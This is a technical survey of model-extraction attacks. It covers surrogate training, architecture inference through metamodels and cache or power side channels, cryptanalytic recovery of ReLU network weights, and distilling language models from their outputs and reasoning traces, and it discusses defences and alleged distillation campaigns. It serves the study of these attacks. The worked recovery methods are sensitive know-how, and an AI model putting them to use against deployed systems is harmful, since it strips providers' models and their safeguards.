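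The lowest average for stolen copies was 73.7%, so an owner might accuse anyone whose network scores above 66%. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations, that threshold is two standard deviations above the highest average for honest networks and 1.7 below the lowest average for copies. It would probably lead to some false accusations and miss some thefts.

Shen and colleagues look for a signal that the surrogate must learn to do its task. They work with graph neural networks, which make predictions about items connected in a network, such as the users of a social platform. Their method selects items close to the target's borders between classes and checks whether the suspect model's outputs for them match the target's. They argue that attackers often query near these borders, so the surrogate will learn where they are.

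In the Fashion-MNIST results, copies agreed with their target much less on adversarial examples, which push images across the target's decision boundaries, than on ordinary images. This could make copies harder to identify by their answers near those boundaries. Independently trained networks presumably also differ most from the target there, but this helps to tell them apart from copies only if the copies stay close enough to the target. Attackers who send random photographs, as in Knockoff Nets, don't aim at the boundaries.

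Dataset inference checks whether a suspect network fits the owner's private training data suspiciously well, so it needs no planted signal. Like membership inference, it relies on networks fitting their training examples more closely than new ones. It works on a surrogate only if the surrogate inherits this closer fit from the target's answers. It could also implicate an honest competitor who trained on some of the same public images, so it suits owners whose data is private.

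Even a reliable test might not help much in court. Oliynyk and colleagues write that current law treats models as trade secrets and that owners lose this protection once a model leaks.

### Comparing the published attacks

It is hard to say which attack gets closest to its target, because few papers test the same situation. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted 47 papers on image classifiers into 24 settings by what the attacker knows, distinguishing four kinds of data, three kinds of output, and whether the surrogate has the target's architecture. They consider a comparison fair only between papers in the same setting. A quarter of the settings contain no papers, and more than half contain at most three. The most studied setting, where the attacker sends unrelated images, gets only class names and uses a different architecture, has at most 11.

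Papers within a setting may still report different measures, and none of the three common ones (accuracy, fidelity and transferability) appears in all 47 papers. Papers also measure transferability differently. The maximum permitted change to an image ranges from 0.01 to 0.9, and some papers make adversarial examples in one step while others use many. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn any image a uniform grey, so the target's misclassification of such an image is not evidence of the copy's quality.

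The choice of tasks also limits the evidence. CIFAR-10 appears in 38 of the papers and MNIST in 21, but only eight use CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Success on easy images doesn't guarantee success on harder ones, as the attacks with random noise showed. None of the papers attacked a vision transformer, a type of network that was among the best on CIFAR-10 at the time. Oliynyk and colleagues also ask researchers to publish failed attacks, since successful ones are more likely to appear in print.

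Reported query counts can overstate how many queries an attack needs, because many papers give the largest number they allowed, although the surrogate may have stopped improving much earlier. Papers also usually allow far more queries than the limits of 100 or 1,000 that some practitioners reported in the survey mentioned earlier. Only a small fraction of the papers used fewer than 1,000 queries, and the only ones that used fewer than 100 were on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers.

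A limit of 1,000 queries would rule out data-free attacks and most of the other published experiments, but it wouldn't protect every model. After 250 queries, the MixMatch surrogates of Jagielski and colleagues agreed with their targets on 88.79% of CIFAR-10 images and 96.38% of images of house numbers. An attacker with few queries can therefore make a fairly close copy of a simple classifier if suitable images are easy to get. The published query budgets are realistic for models that practitioners leave open to unlimited queries.

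## Attacks that recover the architecture or the weights

A surrogate copies the target's behavior, but its architecture and weights can be quite different. Some attackers want the target's actual architecture, or its weights up to rescaling and reordering that no query can detect. They can guess the architecture from the target's answers, watch a side channel while the target runs, or compute the weights from very precise answers.

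### Guessing the architecture from answers

An attacker who can only send queries to a network can still train a classifier to infer how the network was built. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) calls this classifier a metamodel. It takes another network's answers as input and predicts that network's attributes.

To train the metamodel, the researchers first trained 10,000 MNIST digit classifiers with random combinations of settings, which took 40 days of GPU time. They dropped the inaccurate ones and combined some of the rest into ensembles, groups of networks that answer jointly. They then sent the same 100 digits to 5,000 of these classifiers, joined each one's answers into a list of 1,000 probabilities, and trained the metamodel to predict 12 attributes from the list. In another version, they also adjusted the 100 images during training so that the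 answers would reveal more. The table shows the metamodel's accuracy, in per cent, on 1,000 classifiers it hadn't seen.

| Attribute (number of options) | Guessing | 100 digits, probabilities | 100 digits, class names | 100 designed images, class scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling layers present (2) | 50.0 | 94.9 | 58.8 | 99.5 |
| Activation function (4) | 25.0 | 80.6 | 31.2 | 88.4 |
| Convolutional layers (3) | 33.3 | 67.1 | 38.9 | 80.3 |
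| Fully connected layers (3) | 33.3 | 77.3 | 33.7 | 80.2 |
| Number of weights (8) | 12.5 | 41.7 | 19.6 | 45.2 |
| Training algorithm (3) | 33.3 | 71.8 | 36.1 | 79.3 |
| Average of all 12 attributes | 34.9 | 73.4 | 39.5 | 80.1 |

The name of the most likely class reveals little because nearly all accurate classifiers give the same answer for a real digit. The least likely class varies more, and 100 such answers raised the average to 54.4%. Oh and colleagues conclude that 100 single labels already reveal a great deal. This is true of the least likely class, which a service has no reason to return, but hardly true of the most likely one.

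An attacker can design an image so that the class name a classifier returns reveals part of its architecture. The researchers optimised an image so that classifiers with max-pooling would call it a "1" and those without would call it a "0". That single answer correctly showed whether a classifier used max-pooling 94.8% of the time. Such images look unnatural, so a provider who inspects queries might notice them.

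The metamodel can only predict values that appeared in its training data. When the researchers trained it on classifiers with two or three layers of each type and tested it on classifiers with four, it could not predict the correct depth. On the other attributes, the version that used designed images kept 80.7% of its usual advantage over guessing.

The attacker's networks also have to resemble the target. *DREAM* (2023) points out that Oh and colleagues trained theirs on the same data as the target, which an attacker seldom has. It proposes learning features of the answers that stay the same across datasets, so that the attacker can train on different images. A later version, *DREAM* (2024), produces these features with a generator, but still relies on some overlap that makes the attacker's networks answer similarly to the target.

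Training thousands of large networks would take too much computation, so for ImageNet Oh and colleagues used 19 ready-made classifiers from five families, such as VGG and ResNet. The metamodel predicted the right family 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the family alone doesn't determine the number or size of the layers, and the metamodel was always trained on other members of the target's family.

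### What memory and power use reveal

Someone who can run a program on the target's machine may learn the layer sizes without studying any answers. A network spends most of its time multiplying matrices whose sizes depend on its architecture. Multiplying larger matrices takes longer, accesses more memory and uses more energy.

*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) describes an attack that recovers the sizes of the target's matrices through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same chip share. The attacker runs a program on that chip, as can happen in a shared cloud, and knows which software library multiplies the matrices. The attacker fills part of the cache, waits, and times how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means that the target has since used that part of the cache. The library splits large matrices into blocks of a known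 size, so the attacker can work out the size of each matrix by counting its blocks.

In a fully connected network there is one multiplication per layer, and the dimensions of the weight matrix are the numbers of neurons in two neighbouring layers. A convolutional layer takes a little more work. It slides small filters across an image with $D$ channels, and the software first turns each patch that an $R\times R$ filter covers into a column of $DR^2$ numbers. $D$ is also the number of rows in the previous layer's output matrix, so

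$$R=\sqrt{\frac{\text{rows of this layer's input matrix}}{\text{rows of the previous layer's output matrix}}}.$$

Suppose the attacker measures 576 rows for the input and 64 for the previous layer's output. Then $R=\sqrt{576/64}=3$, so the layer uses 3×3 filters. If the filter matrix has 128 rows, the layer has 128 filters.

Some settings remain ambiguous, so the attack produces a list of candidate architectures. For a VGG network running on the OpenBLAS library, it cut the number of possible architectures from more than $10^{35}$ to 16. Yan and colleagues recovered no weights, so an attacker who wants a working copy still has to train one, but trying 16 candidates is feasible.

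*DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used the energy readings that processors provide to software for power management. The attacker again runs a program on the same machine as the target and needs no physical access to it. The readings come only 1,000 times per second, too few to show clear borders between layers, so the researchers trained networks to mark which readings belong to which layer and then predict each layer's settings.

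They estimated the number of filters from the roughly linear relation between a layer's energy readings and the amount of computation it does. A convolutional layer with $N$ filters of size $R\times R$, $D$ input channels and a $W\times H$ output performs $WHR^2DN$ multiplications. With a 32×32 output, 3×3 filters and 64 input channels, each filter takes 589,824 multiplications. If the readings correspond to about 75.5 million multiplications in total, the layer has 128 filters.

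The researchers trained the system on 50,000 energy traces from 10,000 architectures and tested it on 1,152 others. It scored 99.75% on the sequence of layers, based on how many layers one would have to insert, delete or change to correct its prediction. Its weighted F1 score on the settings of each layer was 99.60%. It needed only one trace per target, even for networks as deep as ResNet-152. The test architectures apparently came from the same well-known families as the training ones, so these scores may not carry over to an unusual design.

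A provider can close this kind of channel once it knows about it, but an attacker may still be able to use another. Gao and colleagues read the energy data from inside a Docker container, a common way to run programs in the cloud. They reported the problem to Docker, which acknowledged it in 2023 and planned a fix. They also got similar results from the processor's clock frequency.

Side channels can also reveal weights. According to Jagielski and colleagues, Batina and co-authors recovered the weights of an MNIST network from a microcontroller's electromagnetic emissions, with an average error of 0.0025. This attack requires a probe close to the chip. Foerster and colleagues consider side channels inefficient for recovering weights and say that attackers mainly use them to find architectures.

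### How a kink reveals a neuron's weights

Direct recovery needs no access to the machine, but the usual attack requires a target that accepts any input and returns its raw output with 64-bit precision. The attacker also has to know the architecture, and the network has to use ReLU neurons.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its gradient stays constant until a neuron switches on or off and then jumps, as in the gradient attacks described earlier, so the output has a kink at that point. Consider a network with a single neuron,

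$$f(x)=2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-3x_2+1).$$

When $x_1-3x_2+1$ is negative, the output is zero and the gradient is $(0,0)$. When it is positive, the output is $2x_1-6x_2+2$ and the gradient is $(2,-6)$. The change in the gradient is the neuron's incoming weights $(1,-3)$ multiplied by its outgoing weight 2. The attacker can't separate these two factors but doesn't need to, because multiplying the incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing the outgoing weight by the same number gives an equivalent network.

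A service that returns only outputs doesn't reveal gradients, so the attacker queries a point $x$ on the kink and two points very close to it on either side. For a step $\varepsilon$ in direction $e$, the attacker computes

$$\frac{f(x+\varepsilon e)+f(x-\varepsilon e)-2f(x)}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is zero wherever the output is linear. At the point $(-1,0)$, which lies on the kink, it is 2 along $x_1$ and 6 along $x_2$. Both numbers are positive, so they give the attacker only the sizes of the weights, not their signs. A step along both inputs at once gives 4. If the weights had the same sign, it would give $2+6=8$, so their signs differ and their ratio is −3. The position of the kink then gives the bias, because $-1-3\cdot0+b=0$ only if $b=1$.

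The overall sign is still unknown. With $z=x_1-3x_2+1$, it is always true that

$$2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)+2z.$$

The term $2z$ is linear and has no kink, so a neuron with weights $(1,-3)$ and one with $(-1,3)$ produce the same kink. In a larger network, other neurons could account for the linear term, so the attacker needs more than the kink to tell on which side the neuron is active.

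### Networks with one hidden layer

Jagielski and colleagues built a working attack on networks with one hidden layer, which they call two-layer networks because they count the output layer. The attacker first looks for kinks by moving the input along a random straight line. Suppose the output is 0 with slope 1 at one end of a segment, and 22 with slope 3 at the other end, ten units away. If there is only one kink between them, it must be where the lines extended from the two ends meet, at position 4, with an output of 4. The attacker checks this with one more query. If the output is not 4, the segment contains more than one kink and the attacker searches shorter segments.

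To find the signs, the attacker looks for an input at which every hidden neuron receives only its bias, and then for a direction that changes what just one neuron receives. The output should change when the input moves one way along that direction but not the other. This method requires more input numbers than hidden neurons. Once the attacker knows the hidden layer, they can find the output layer by solving a set of linear equations.

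On MNIST networks with 12,500 to 50,000 weights, the recovered copies agreed with the target on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 weights, they disagreed on two images. The smallest networks took about 150,000 queries and the largest about 1.2 million. The average error in the first layer's weights was 0.0000009, far smaller than in the electromagnetic attack on a network of similar size.

This precision depends on the precision of the answers. If a service rounds its output to four decimal places, a step of a millionth across the kink above changes the output by two millionths, too little to change the rounded answer. A larger step changes the output more but may cross other kinks. Jagielski and colleagues concede that their direct attack fails against a service that perturbs its probabilities, withholds some of them or returns only class names.

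### From one layer to the next

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended the method to networks with several hidden layers. They compare the attack to breaking a cipher, where an attacker chooses messages, sees their encrypted form and works out the key. Cryptographers design ciphers to withstand this, but nobody designs neural networks to hide their weights from people who can query them.

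Their attack recovers the first hidden layer and then "peels it off". The attacker can compute that layer's output for any input, and so can treat the second layer as if it were the first. The attacker sets aside any kinks found so far that come from layers already recovered and groups the rest by neuron, since all the kinks of one neuron must yield the same weights.

On an MNIST network with one hidden layer and about 100,000 weights, the attack took about three million queries and less than an hour. For inputs between 0 and 1, the copy's output differed from the target's by at most about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. When Carlini and colleagues ran the earlier attack by Jagielski's group on a network of this size, the worst-case error was about 34. A copy can therefore agree with the target on almost every test image and still be far from functionally equivalent.

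The largest of the deeper networks in these tests had two hidden layers and only 4,020 weights, and the only one with three hidden layers had 1,110. Finding the signs in a layer could also mean trying every combination, about $10^{15}$ for 50 neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) avoids that search. Its attack nudges the input in the direction that affects one neuron most, then in the opposite direction, and compares how much the output changes each time. It repeats this at many kinks and takes a vote. The demonstration used a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million weights, but Foerster and colleagues point out that it tested only the sign recovery and assumed that the rest of the attack had succeeded.

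Foerster and colleagues combined the two parts of the attack, recovering the weights up to sign and recovering the signs, and tested them on networks trained for real tasks. Recovering the signs no longer took much time, so the bottleneck became recovering the weights up to sign. The attack took 98 minutes on an MNIST network with two hidden layers and 16,721 weights. On another MNIST network, with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, it had recovered 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer and none in the eighth after 36 hours.

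They give two reasons. First, real tasks produce neurons that are rarely active, so it is hard to find inputs that switch them. Second, one wrong sign in a layer makes it impossible to recover the next layer. The result also depends on luck. In a network with three hidden layers, three attempts on the second layer took over 1,000 seconds each and got 4, 5 and 10 neurons wrong. A fourth attempt, which differed only in its random seed, took 54 seconds and made no mistakes.

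### Deeper networks

*Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that all earlier work recovered weights in at most three layers. One of the two causes it identifies is that attacks mix up kinks from deeper layers with those of the layer under attack. It proposes recognising the deeper layers' kinks and discarding them.

The other problem is that the attacker controls a deep layer only through the layers before it. Suppose that near some input only five neurons in the second layer are active, while ten are active in the third. Small changes to the input can then move the third layer's outputs in at most five independent directions, too few to determine the ten weights from its active neurons to a neuron in the next layer. The remedy is to combine kinks of the same neuron from different parts of the input space.

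*Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) distinguishes a lack of independent directions, which can prevent the attacker from recovering a neuron at all, from the milder problem of inactive neurons. A neuron that is inactive at a kink hides the weight that leads from it to the neuron being recovered, so the attacker gets only part of the weight vector and can look for the rest elsewhere.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the attacker know the architecture. The attack guesses the width of a layer, starting at one neuron, and increases the guess until the equations show that it is too large. If the layer has 20 neurons and the attacker assumes 21, the extra neuron contributes nothing to the target's output, so the equations give zero for every weight leading out of it.

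They also have a faster test for networks whose layers never get wider. When the guess at the number of neurons in a layer is right, the attacker can nudge the input to one neuron up or down while holding the rest of the layer still, and exactly one of the two nudges leaves the output unchanged. When the guess is too low, the neurons the attacker missed also move, and both nudges change the output.

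Shen and colleagues recovered the architecture of every network they tested. The attack on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and about 55,000 weights took 44 minutes and 8.4 million queries with the faster test, or two and a half hours and 13.6 million queries with the other. In some runs on smaller networks they supplied the correct signs, so those runs weren't complete attacks. The method still needs raw 64-bit outputs and a fully connected ReLU network.

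The dependence on ReLU is the hardest to remove. Carlini and colleagues call it the only fundamental assumption of their attack. A smooth activation function such as tanh has no kinks, so the output curves everywhere, with every neuron contributing to the curvature at once. The advances on depth and unknown architectures don't remove this dependence.

### Working from class names alone

If a service returns only class names, which hide kinks in the output, the attacker can still find inputs on the border between two classes. The border bends where a neuron switches on or off and is flat elsewhere. The attacker can measure the direction perpendicular to the border on each side of a bend. The neuron's weight vector is a combination of these two directions, so one bend confines it to a plane. Bends caused by the same neuron in different places usually give different planes, and the weight vector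 lies where they intersect.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presents what it calls the first functionally equivalent attack on ReLU networks in the hard-label setting. The attack covers networks with up to 100,000 weights and takes several hours on a single processor core. It is less clear how the required computation grows with depth, and *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) challenges the view that it stays manageable.

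Signs are still hard to recover in this setting. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the recovery of weights up to sign and also applies it to convolutional networks. But in its tests, an existing sign-recovery method got some signs wrong in the deep layers of a network with four hidden layers. The experiments on fully connected networks therefore gave the attack the true weights of all earlier layers, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

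*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) covers the whole attack on models with six hidden layers, using 400,000 bends for each. Some weights never show up at any bend of their own neuron, so the attack recovers them from bends in the next layer. Hiding the probabilities therefore no longer fully prevents direct recovery, although it makes the attack much harder.

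### The last layer of a language model

Direct recovery has also worked on commercial language models, but only for their last layer. A language model assigns a score to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. It computes these scores by multiplying a list $h$ of $d$ internal numbers by a matrix $W$, which has one row per vocabulary entry. The vocabulary is far larger than $d$, so the scores can't all vary independently.

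Suppose there are three words and two internal numbers, and the rows of $W$ are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The third score is then always the sum of the other two, as in $(2,1,3)$ or $(0,4,4)$. An attacker who collects scores for many prompts finds that they all lie in a plane, so $d=2$. The plane also determines $W$ up to multiplication by an invertible matrix $G$, because $Wh=(WG)(G^{-1}h)$.

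Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this to OpenAI's services. They recovered the last layer of two older models for under $20, and found that $d$ was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also found $d$ for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. The services didn't return complete lists of scores, but customers could raise the scores of chosen words, which let the researchers reconstruct the rest. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to make this harder. The attack reveals only the model's width and one of its many layers, which isn't enough to run the model.

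### Combining recovery with a surrogate

An attacker can use partial knowledge of the target to train a better surrogate. In the simplest case, the attacker finds the target's architecture through a side channel or a metamodel and uses it for the surrogate. The earlier experiments showed that this adds little fidelity but may improve adversarial examples.

Oh and colleagues tested on ImageNet whether predicting the target's architecture family helps an attacker fool it. Adversarial examples made against networks from the predicted family led the target to misclassify 85.7% of images, compared with 82.2% for examples made against a mixture of families. Knowing the true family gave 86.2%. The gain is small, and these classifiers already misclassified around 30% of unaltered images.

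DeepSteal, an attack from 2022, starts from partly leaked weights. According to Gao and colleagues, it exploits Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which repeated access to one row disturbs neighbouring rows, and the attacker must know the architecture. The attacker gets only some of the bits of each weight, but these narrow its possible values. For example, an eight-bit weight between −128 and 127 that begins with 01 must lie between 64 and 127. The attacker then trains a surrogate, keeping its weights close to the ranges that the leaked bits allow, and the training fills in the missing bits.

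Jagielski and colleagues instead used training to correct errors left by direct recovery. About one in 10,000 of their gradient estimates was wrong. A single wrong weight has little effect by itself, but it also produces a wrong bias, which affects the neuron on every input. They therefore kept the recovered first-layer weights fixed and used gradient descent to learn the whole output layer and a correction to the biases.

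With this repair, copies of networks with 100,000 weights agreed with the target on every test image. At 400,000 weights, fidelity was 99.31% after about 4.8 million queries. In the worst case, the repair raised fidelity from 80% to 99.75%. Every adversarial example made on the repaired copies also fooled the target. Fixing the recovered weights removes most of the freedom that makes ordinary surrogates differ from their target.

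### Access, cost and fidelity compared

Direct recovery takes far more queries per weight than surrogate training. Jagielski and colleagues needed about 150,000 queries to recover a digit classifier with 12,500 weights. They used roughly as many to train a surrogate of the ImageNet model, which has 193 million weights, but public images and architectures supplied most of what that surrogate needed. Direct recovery doesn't benefit from these resources, but it also needs no suitable images, and its copies can be almost exact.

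| Attack | Access | What the attacker must know | Queries | Largest target in the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate training | Class names or probabilities | Nothing about the target, but suitable images help | Usually 10,000 to 50,000, or millions without real images | 193 million weights | Working copy, with about 90–97% fidelity on CIFAR-10 when the images suit the task |
| Metamodel | Probabilities | The likely options for each attribute | 100 to 1,000 | ImageNet classifiers | 73–80% of attributes right on MNIST, or the family on ImageNet |
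| Cache side channel | A program on the same chip | The matrix library | The target only has to run | VGG | 16 candidate architectures, no weights |
| Power side channel | Energy readings from the same machine | Similar architectures to train on | One trace | ResNet-152 | 99.75% score on the layer sequence, no weights |
| Direct recovery, 2020 | Raw 64-bit outputs for any input | The architecture, with ReLU neurons | 3 million | 100,000 weights, one hidden layer | Worst-case error of about $2^{-25}$ |
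| Direct recovery without the architecture, 2026 | Raw 64-bit outputs for any input | That the network is fully connected, with ReLU neurons | 8 to 14 million | 55,000 weights, two hidden layers | Architecture and weights, with an error of about $2^{-26}$ |
| Direct recovery repaired by training | Raw 64-bit outputs for any input | The architecture, with ReLU neurons, and some training data | 4.8 million | 400,000 weights, one hidden layer | 99.31% fidelity |

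## Copying language models from their text

Direct recovery has yielded only the last layer of a commercial language model. To copy what such a model can do, an attacker has to train a surrogate on its answers. Each answer may be hundreds of words long, so it gives the surrogate much more to learn from than a class name does, but it is harder to judge how closely the surrogate matches the original.

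### Fine-tuning on prompts and responses

The attacker starts with a pre-trained language model, usually one whose developer has published the weights. This model, the surrogate, can already produce fluent text and answer many factual questions. The attacker sends prompts to the target, saves the responses and trains the surrogate further on the prompt-response pairs, a step called fine-tuning.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. For a prompt $q$ and a response made of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, a surrogate with weights $\theta$ gives each token a probability that depends on the prompt and on all the tokens before it. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, which Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, also use to describe the attack:

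$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P_\theta(y_t\mid q,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the target answers "It is Canberra". If the surrogate gives these three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is $0.51+0.11+1.61=2.23$. Most of the loss comes from "Canberra", because the surrogate gave another city a higher probability, so training changes the surrogate's prediction most at that token.

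Training a surrogate on a language model's text uses the same hard-label loss as the image attacks, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. A response of 500 tokens contains 500 labels, although many of them are easy to guess from the preceding words. The attacker doesn't see the probabilities of the tokens that the target didn't output. But services usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so an attacker who repeats a prompt gets different responses and can estimate how likely each response is.

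### Judging a copied text

Counting identical answers, as researchers do to measure the fidelity of surrogate image classifiers, is useless for long texts. A surrogate that matched each token of a 500-token response with 99% probability would reproduce the whole response only about 0.7% of the time ($0.99^{500}$). Even the target may word its answer differently when given the same prompt again.

Researchers instead measure several things separately. For capability, they ask questions with known answers and count how many the surrogate gets right. For fidelity, they often compare the wording of the two responses. One such measure, BERTScore, pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, judged by the embeddings of a language model, and averages the similarities into a score $F$. Even unrelated texts get a fairly high $F$, so researchers subtract their average score $b$ and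 rescale:

$$F'=\frac{F-b}{1-b}.$$

Identical texts then score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. With $b=0.85$, for example, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.33. The measure can be badly misleading about facts, because it scores "It is Sydney" and "It is Canberra" as very similar.

### Style without knowledge

Early attacks on language models dealt with short answers. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2020) copied models built on BERT, a language model released by Google that others fine-tuned for tasks such as answering questions about a passage. The surrogates also started from pre-trained models of this kind. Random sequences of words, adapted to each task by a few rules, were enough to train copies that did only slightly worse than the originals, for a few hundred dollars. A surrogate of a CIFAR-10 classifier had learned nothing from random noise. The difference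 is probably that the BERT surrogates had already learned the language in pre-training and only had to learn the task.

In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) trained surrogates on the output of three commercial translation services. The surrogates came within 0.6 points of the services on BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a human translation. Inputs they designed to make the surrogates mistranslate also made the services mistranslate.

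Translation is a single task, but people ask ChatGPT about almost anything, so any collection of its responses covers only a small part of what it can do. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the copies' responses as competitive with ChatGPT's, but the copies had picked up its style without its factual accuracy. More targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data barely covered.

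Imitation models probably learn ChatGPT's style more easily than its knowledge because every response in the training data shows the style, while a fact appears only in the responses that mention it. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more by building better base models than by imitation.

### Reasoning traces as training data

That verdict came before models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers call the written steps a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. If a surrogate is trained only on the answer to $17\times24$, its training data contains "408" but no method for getting there. A trace might read $17\times20=340$, $17\times4=68$, $340+68=408$, and each step is easy to predict from the ones before it. The same steps work for other numbers. Methods like this recur in many traces, as style does, so the attacker doesn't need to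 collect a response to every question.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading US developers, therefore counts training on these traces among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation, its term for distilling a model's capabilities without authorisation. It adds that the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain and how much computing power is available for training. Providers commonly hide the full trace and show customers a summary with the final answer.

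*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who fine-tunes the surrogate and then trains it further by reinforcement learning. The surrogate attempts problems, and the training rewards attempts that succeed. A program can often check answers in mathematics or code, so this stage needs no further answers from the target. A surrogate that would have looked like a failed imitation by the standards of 2023 can therefore still be a useful starting point.

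Javaheri and colleagues report that simple attacks, using data that existing services readily return, improved a surrogate's reasoning as much as sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden trace. If this holds up, hiding the trace protects models less than providers hope. Imitation remains a poor way to acquire facts, because a surrogate can't work out things such as who won an election by trial and error. Gudibande and colleagues' conclusion still seems reasonable for broad knowledge, but it is too pessimistic for reasoning.

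### How much cyber capability passes over

OpenAI's post *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) examines a more specific worry. A surrogate could learn from harmless help with code and defensive security, then use those skills for attacks that the target would refuse to assist, because the surrogate doesn't automatically inherit the target's safeguards.

The company's internal study started each training run from the same pre-trained model. One version learned from what customers can normally see: final responses, reasoning summaries and the target's interactions with tools. The other had access to the target's exact reasoning traces. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* adds that the training material consisted of programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks.

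After fine-tuning, the surrogate trained on the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity benchmarks than the one trained only on summaries. The researchers then trained both further with reinforcement learning. After that, the surrogate trained on exact traces was ahead only when each model could use the largest amount of computation tested for its answers. With less computation, the one trained on summaries did better.

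OpenAI interprets this as evidence that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyber capability. The fine-tuning results support this, as do the results at the highest setting, which probably matters most for difficult attacks. The reversal at lower settings is evidence against it and fits the claim of Javaheri and colleagues that later training makes up for missing traces. The comparison also measures only what the exact traces add. A provider would also want to know how much capability passes through the visible responses, since it can't withhold those from paying customers.

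### Six attacks under the same conditions

Papers on copying language models differ in their targets, prompts and budgets, as the papers on image classifiers do. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark designed to remove those differences. It covers six attacks on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion weights. Every surrogate started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion. The attacker saw only text and could send 1,000 queries, drawn from or based on a pool of twelve public datasets.

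The table gives the average accuracy over six tasks and the separate results for two of them, MMLU and GSM8K. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. Similarity is the rescaled BERTScore between the surrogate's responses and the target's. Repetition measures how often sequences of four tokens recur, so lower is better.

| Attack | What the surrogate learns from | Average | MMLU | GSM8K | Similarity | Repetition |
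|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The target's responses | 61.10% | 58.64% | 84.84% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | Answers picked out of the responses | 61.05% | 63.35% | 77.48% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LoRD | Responses and its own attempts, compared in pairs | 57.41% | 46.40% | 84.46% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| SODA | A preference for the target's response over its own | 61.12% | 58.47% | 85.06% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
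| GAD | A discriminator that judges its responses | 55.80% | 35.10% | 86.05% | 0.148 | 0.563 |
| QEDKS | Responses to generated follow-up questions | 59.10% | 58.52% | 84.08% | 0.349 | 0.119 |

SeqKD, which simply minimises the loss given above, was within 0.02 points of the best average. The more elaborate methods brought no consistent gain. GAD did best on GSM8K but reached only 35.10% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%, and its responses were very repetitive.

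Here too, a surrogate can be accurate without closely matching its target. Model Leeching had nearly the best accuracy but by far the lowest similarity, because its surrogate trained on bare answers and never learned to write like the target. This matters little to an attacker who wants a model that solves the tasks, but QEDKS is the better attack for predicting what the target will write, even though its average accuracy is two points lower.

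These scores don't show how much the surrogates learned from the attack. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could already follow instructions and solve problems, and the comparison doesn't include its scores from before the attack. The target and surrogate also come from the same family of models, so their responses may have been similar from the start.

More queries didn't reliably produce better copies. Liu and colleagues reran four of the attacks with 100 and 10,000 queries. SeqKD's accuracy stayed about the same and SODA's rose slightly, but at 10,000 queries both scored much lower on similarity and produced more repetitive text. Model Leeching and QEDKS lost accuracy. Larger budgets nearly always gave better copies of image classifiers, possibly because the image surrogates had to learn the task from the answers, whereas the language models could already do it and could lose some of that ability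 in fine-tuning.

### The alleged campaigns

American accusations against Chinese developers involve far more queries. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek take large volumes of data through OpenAI's programming interface as early as 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. Aesop Academy (2026) names the accused firms as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, says more cautiously that the purpose was probably to train a competing model.

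Google also reported that month more than 100,000 requests in a single campaign against its Gemini model, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to the US Congress (The Decoder, *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*).

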